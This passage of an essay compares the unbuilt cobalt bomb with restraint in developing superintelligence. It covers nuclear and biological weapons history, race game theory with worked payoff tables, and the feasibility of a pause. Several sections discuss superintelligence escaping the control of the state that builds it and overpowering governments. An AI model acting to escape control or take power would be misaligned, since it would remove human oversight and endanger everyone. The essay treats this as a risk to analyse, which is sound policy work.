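The best support for the norm explanation comes from the history of nuclear weapons generally. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders refrained from using nuclear weapons after 1945 partly because people came to regard their use as wrong. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this restraint, since the United States also held back against enemies without nuclear weapons. Kahn made a similar observation at the time, writing in a passage that Wohlstetter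 reprints that, whatever officials said, it would be "almost unthinkable" for either superpower to use atomic weapons against a small country that had none.

A norm is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because governments forgo weapons they think useless as well as weapons they think wrong. Scholars therefore look at what officials say in private, especially officials who would like to be rid of the norm. Tannenwald has good evidence of this kind in the record of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, where President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. Their wish to destroy it implies that it constrained them.

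Other scholars question how strong the taboo is. In *Atomic Aversion*, a 2013 survey experiment, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would support a nuclear strike if it were expected to work better than a conventional one.

No record like the one from 1953 is known for salted weapons. No published minutes show a minister rejecting a general's request for a cobalt bomb as monstrous, or an official complaining that public feeling had ruled it out. Secrecy may partly explain this. A very strong norm might also leave little trace, because nobody would propose the weapon, and the reaction to Kahn's briefings fits that reading. But several governments were willing to develop and test radiological weapons, which does not suggest a strong norm. Potter and colleagues ask whether a taboo exists, but the causes they give for the programmes' decline are mostly practical.

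Tannenwald's argument is also difficult to apply here because the taboo she describes concerns the use of nuclear weapons, and the superpowers built tens of thousands of them while it was taking hold. A norm against using cobalt bombs would not by itself have stopped a state from building them.

### The hydrogen bomb as a contrast

Weeks before Szilard's broadcast, the American government had overridden a moral objection to a weapon it expected to be useful. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989) traces the argument. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, some government advisers proposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The scientists on the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission opposed it, and two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote a separate report at the end of October. They argued that the weapon's existence was a danger to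 all humanity because its destructiveness had no limit, and they called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light."

On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would try to build the hydrogen bomb, despite written objections from some of the country's most respected physicists. The objectors were less steady than their language suggests. Oppenheimer and Fermi had supported the bomb during the war, turned against it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported work on it again by 1947. In 1949 Fermi reluctantly accepted that the United States would have to develop it if the Soviets did, while Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, opposed it even in that case.

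Fermi and Rabi's objection applies at least as strongly to a cobalt bomb, but the demand for the two weapons differed. Many officials believed that the Soviet Union might get the hydrogen bomb first and gain an advantage from it, and nobody is known to have believed this about a cobalt bomb. The contrast therefore favours the utility explanation, but it compares only two weapons, and Szilard's was the more extreme. A moral objection that failed against the hydrogen bomb might still have succeeded against a weapon meant to kill everyone, but no government is known to have wanted a cobalt bomb enough to test this.

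### Biological weapons

Biological weapons allow a better test, because two states faced the same norm and acted differently. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them for the United States, which had an arsenal and had tested such weapons over large areas of the Pacific. This case meets the conditions for restraint far better than the cobalt bomb does, because the capability existed, some in the military wanted to keep it, and the president publicly gave it up. Nixon warned that the weapons could cause global epidemics. His advisers also thought that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that American work on them might help poorer countries acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Concern about the danger played some part, but the United States gave up little by acting on it.

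The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992. Although the norm had become a binding treaty, it did not stop a government that thought the weapons worth having. It did affect that government's behaviour, since Soviet officials went to great trouble to hide the work. The case is imperfect evidence, because some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Still, it shows that a norm can make a state reluctant to violate it openly without preventing the state from building the weapon.

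## What the case can show about restraint in AI

The cobalt bomb appears in writing on existential risks, which are events that could kill all humans or permanently ruin their future, but mostly as an example of a danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord mentions the hypothetical cobalt bomb as a way someone might deliberately try to destroy humanity. Ord says such a bomb may be beyond present abilities, and credits the idea to Szilard in a footnote. The online essay *the future of nuclear war* describes cobalt as a coating that would greatly increase the fallout from a 10-gigaton bomb.

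After reading Ord's footnote, Michael Aird, another writer on existential risk, worried that the warning itself might be a clear case of an attention hazard. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the added risk that comes from pointing out a dangerous idea, even one already public. A warning shortens the search for someone who wants to do harm and has many options to consider. Lilienthal had made much the same complaint in 1950.

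The historical record gives little support to the worry that publicising a weapon encourages governments to build it. Aird suspected that several governments had tried to develop the cobalt bomb after Szilard's 1950 broadcast, but was relying on the unsourced story about the US Air Force. The American, Soviet and British radiological programmes all began before 1950. The worry may apply better to AI. Szilard publicised a weapon that would be of little use to its owner. But anyone who warns that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could overpower every army is also telling ambitious governments that it could overpower their enemies.

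Searches found no work on AI governance that cites the cobalt bomb as a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It covers the failed postwar plan for international control of atomic energy, nuclear inspections, arms treaties and Szilard's early efforts to keep fission research secret, but not the cobalt bomb. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence use other episodes. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes how some Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and how the project went ahead after they calculated that this was extremely unlikely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Soviet Dead Hand system, but as a sign that some states might hand nuclear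 launch decisions to AI.

### Unbuilt technologies in general

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, makes the wider argument that states leave dangerous technologies unbuilt more often than people think. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on the legal website Verfassungsblog, lists dozens of technologies that governments or inventors delayed or abandoned. They include radiological weapons, most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton (10,000-megaton) bomb, which is slightly more than the lower estimate for Szilard's entire scheme.

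Teller's bomb is a better precedent than the cobalt bomb in one respect, because it had an influential advocate. But Maas says only that it stayed on the drawing board, not whether danger, cost or a lack of suitable targets stopped it. The list also includes one case from AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. This was a change of priorities, and it did not stop anyone else from building such machines.

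Maas thinks two biases make people too pessimistic about restraint. First, people remember the weapons that states built and the arms control that failed, while proposals that came to nothing get little attention. Second, when a state gives up a technology because of its risks or for moral reasons, later observers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to develop it if it had been workable.

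The second bias could affect the utility explanation, since it is easy to call a weapon useless once everyone has done without it, but people called the cobalt bomb useless at the time. Cockcroft dismissed it in 1955, when hydrogen bombs were still new, and Kahn's officers recoiled from a doomsday machine at the height of the arms race. The cobalt bomb also has not been forgotten. It is much more famous than most weapons that states built, partly because of *Dr. Strangelove*, and its fame may lead people to credit governments with more restraint than they showed.

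A stricter test is whether someone gave up a technology that they had strong reasons to want. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a research group's list of such cases, reserves the name "resisted technological temptations" for those in which concern about harm to others, or other harm that would not soon reach the decision-maker, outweighed the incentive. The group has investigated three:

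- geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate, which it values at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century
- nuclear power in some countries, at 1 to 10 billion dollars a year
- vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers

The cobalt bomb would fail this test, because there was little incentive to build it and it would have killed its owners too. The three cases are closer to AI because people gave up something valuable. They are still imperfect precedents, since many countries kept nuclear power and most of the benefit from geoengineering lies in the future.

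Maas does not expect restraint in AI to be easy. States found it easier to abandon a technology when it took long and uncertain development with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. These conditions are weaker or absent for AI. AI also lacks many features that have helped states agree to ban weapons.

### A weapon that escapes its owner

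The cobalt bomb may be a relevant precedent for AI even if states left it unbuilt because it was useless, while AI is useful. Kahn's main objection to a doomsday machine was that nobody could control it. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would escape their control would have the same reason not to build it, even if they cared only about their own country.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower every government's security forces. Nuclear weapons are tools that people decide to use, whereas superintelligent systems would pursue objectives of their own. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

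Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a more detailed version in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from a belief already held by supporters of an American race to superintelligence, that the first state to have it would gain a decisive advantage over every other military. If that is true, a system that escaped could also overpower the state that built it. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

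They argue that the same belief also makes AI more likely to escape control. A state can gain a decisive lead only if AI improves extremely fast, because otherwise its rivals would see the lead coming and catch up or attack. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones. Racing makes this worse by drawing people and money away from research on control. Even if a state kept control of its AI, a frightened rival could attack before the project was finished, or the few people in charge of the system could seize power at home.

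Neither Miotti nor Katzke and Futerman mention the cobalt bomb, and the bomb is an imperfect comparison for superintelligence. A doomsday machine kills its owner when it works as designed, while superintelligence would do so only if control failed, so a leader who expects to keep control has no reason to think superintelligence useless. Any physicist could check Szilard's arithmetic, but nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, and experts disagree about how hard it would be to control.

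Believing in the danger may not be enough either. Miotti points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has repeatedly called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and also describes OpenAI as a superintelligence research company. Altman may think OpenAI can control superintelligence, or that others will build it anyway. A government that held either belief could also accept the warning and keep developing the technology.

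### Why AI is harder to leave alone

Unlike a half-finished cobalt bomb, which is worth nothing, AI can be sold at every stage of its development. To stop short of superintelligence, a country has to give up better products and weapons while they still seem safe. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because its civilian and military uses are nearly impossible to tell apart and both will spread through the economy. They would restrict only projects aimed at superintelligence, which they expect to be distinguishable from most civilian work and which no economy yet depends on.

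Recent events make that separation look doubtful. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities, then later released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, to the public. The same line of research produced both a commercial product and a security threat. Katzke and Futerman also concede that their proposal would be harder to enforce if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms reduced the computing power they need.

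It is also unclear where the danger begins with AI. Szilard could estimate how much cobalt would kill everyone, and a government could build ordinary hydrogen bombs without approaching that amount. AI has no comparable figure. As Rendall and colleagues note, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A government trying to stop just short of the danger point could easily pass it without noticing.

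Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas only a state with a hydrogen bomb programme could have built Szilard's weapon. A president's private reluctance might have been enough to stop a cobalt bomb, but to stop a company the government would also have to pass and enforce a law. Governments do have some leverage. Miotti notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and that the huge data centres that use these chips are visible in satellite images.

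The largest difference between AI and the cobalt bomb may be what the winner expects to gain. According to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, many leaders expect AI with broadly human-level abilities to be militarily decisive. The article's analogy is the Allies in the Second World War having tens of millions of Oppenheimers and Szilards instead of one of each. The gain may be smaller than this suggests. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other writers who think that spies would soon erase any lead. But a leader who expects a decisive advantage, even wrongly, has a motive to build AI that nobody had for the cobalt bomb.

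### A worked example

Suppose a state that builds superintelligence alone gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 90 in a catastrophe, and gets 0 if nobody builds. If the risk of catastrophe is p, building is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p on average, which is positive only if p is below 10 per cent.

Now suppose that a rival will build regardless, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the state stays out and the rival succeeds, the state loses 20 by being left behind. If the state matches the rival, it avoids that loss but gains nothing. The expected loss from staying out is therefore 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20 = 27. The expected loss from joining is 90 times the total risk from the two projects, so the state joins if that total is below 30 per cent. A state that would refuse to run an 11 per cent risk alone will therefore help to create a 29 per cent risk because its rival is building.

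A state would gain almost nothing by building a cobalt bomb and lose almost nothing if only its rival had one, because ordinary hydrogen bombs already deter attack. Building one would only add risk, whatever the rival did.

The outcome for AI depends heavily on how risky leaders think AI is. The table uses the same values for two identical states whose projects could each independently cause a catastrophe.

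| Risk from each project | Building alone | Staying out while the rival builds | Building alongside the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5 | −23.5 | −8.8 |
| 15% | −5 | −30.5 | −25.0 |
| 25% | −15 | −37.5 | −39.4 |

At 5 per cent, each state builds regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 per cent, each state builds if it expects its rival to build and refrains if it expects its rival to refrain, which is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. At 25 per cent, neither state builds, regardless of what the other does, and superintelligence is as unattractive as the cobalt bomb. With these values, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma at 10 per cent, and the trust dilemma ends at about 22 per cent.

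Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, but a trust dilemma can still require very good inspections. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both build, and if only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then refrain if it thinks the chance that the other will refrain is more than one in nine, so even weak inspections might be enough. But in the 15 per cent row above, it would need to be about 52 per cent confident that the other will refrain. If its leaders thought that domination by a rival was as bad as extinction, as Katzke and Futerman assume, the loss from being left behind would rise from 20 to 90, and the state would need to be about 93 per cent confident.

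Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with higher risks in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). In it, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its competitor does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the competitor will rush, your country has a strong reason to rush too. If the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and a more favourable world order may not be worth that. But Carlsmith warns that a government that does not believe in the danger may rush whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

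### What governments seem to believe

American policy suggests that the country's leaders see AI as a prize. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI with human-level general abilities. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race, and Rendall and colleagues quote the president as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These slogans may exaggerate what officials think in private, but nobody talks about a doomsday machine as something to win.

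The government has also responded to the danger. After Anthropic withheld Mythos, an executive order set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release, according to Miotti. The administration later used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to disable both. Barring foreigners makes sense if the technology is a powerful tool that enemies might use, but it would do little about a system that could escape from the Americans who built it.

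Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States does not yet face a rival that will build it whatever America does, and American talk of winning the race could help create one. China's behaviour, like the absence of cobalt bombs, is hard to interpret because more than one motive could explain it. Its leaders may fear losing control, but they may also doubt that superintelligence is near, or prefer to spend the money on more ordinary uses of AI.

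Support for a ban has grown, though mostly among people who do not run governments. In the autumn of 2025, leading AI scientists called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined the call. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of the danger of extinction and called for binding limits. Yet Miotti, who has good reason to emphasize this support, concedes that most policymakers do not take the danger seriously and that Washington has very little interest in international cooperation.

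Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement with other countries to use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) more modestly suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, so that its adversaries have less reason to attack first. This would limit how the country uses powerful AI but would not stop the country from building it.

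Carlsmith thinks an agreement to slow down is possible but would be hard to sustain. A large coalition could watch chips and data centres, but it could not easily detect research on better algorithms. According to one estimate Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half years. Carlsmith therefore thinks a pause of at least a few years is feasible, but doubts one could last for decades.

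A pause would also need some way to end. To show that its next system was safe, a country might have to reveal its most valuable secrets to inspectors who could pass them to a rival. Whoever enforced the pause could gain a dangerous amount of power, and democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. A ban on cobalt bombs would have raised few of these difficulties, since nobody would have needed to decide when to start building them.

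Carlsmith thinks political will is the first obstacle and that it could change quickly as evidence of danger accumulates. But Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to make secret projects easier within a few years, and *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they want to.
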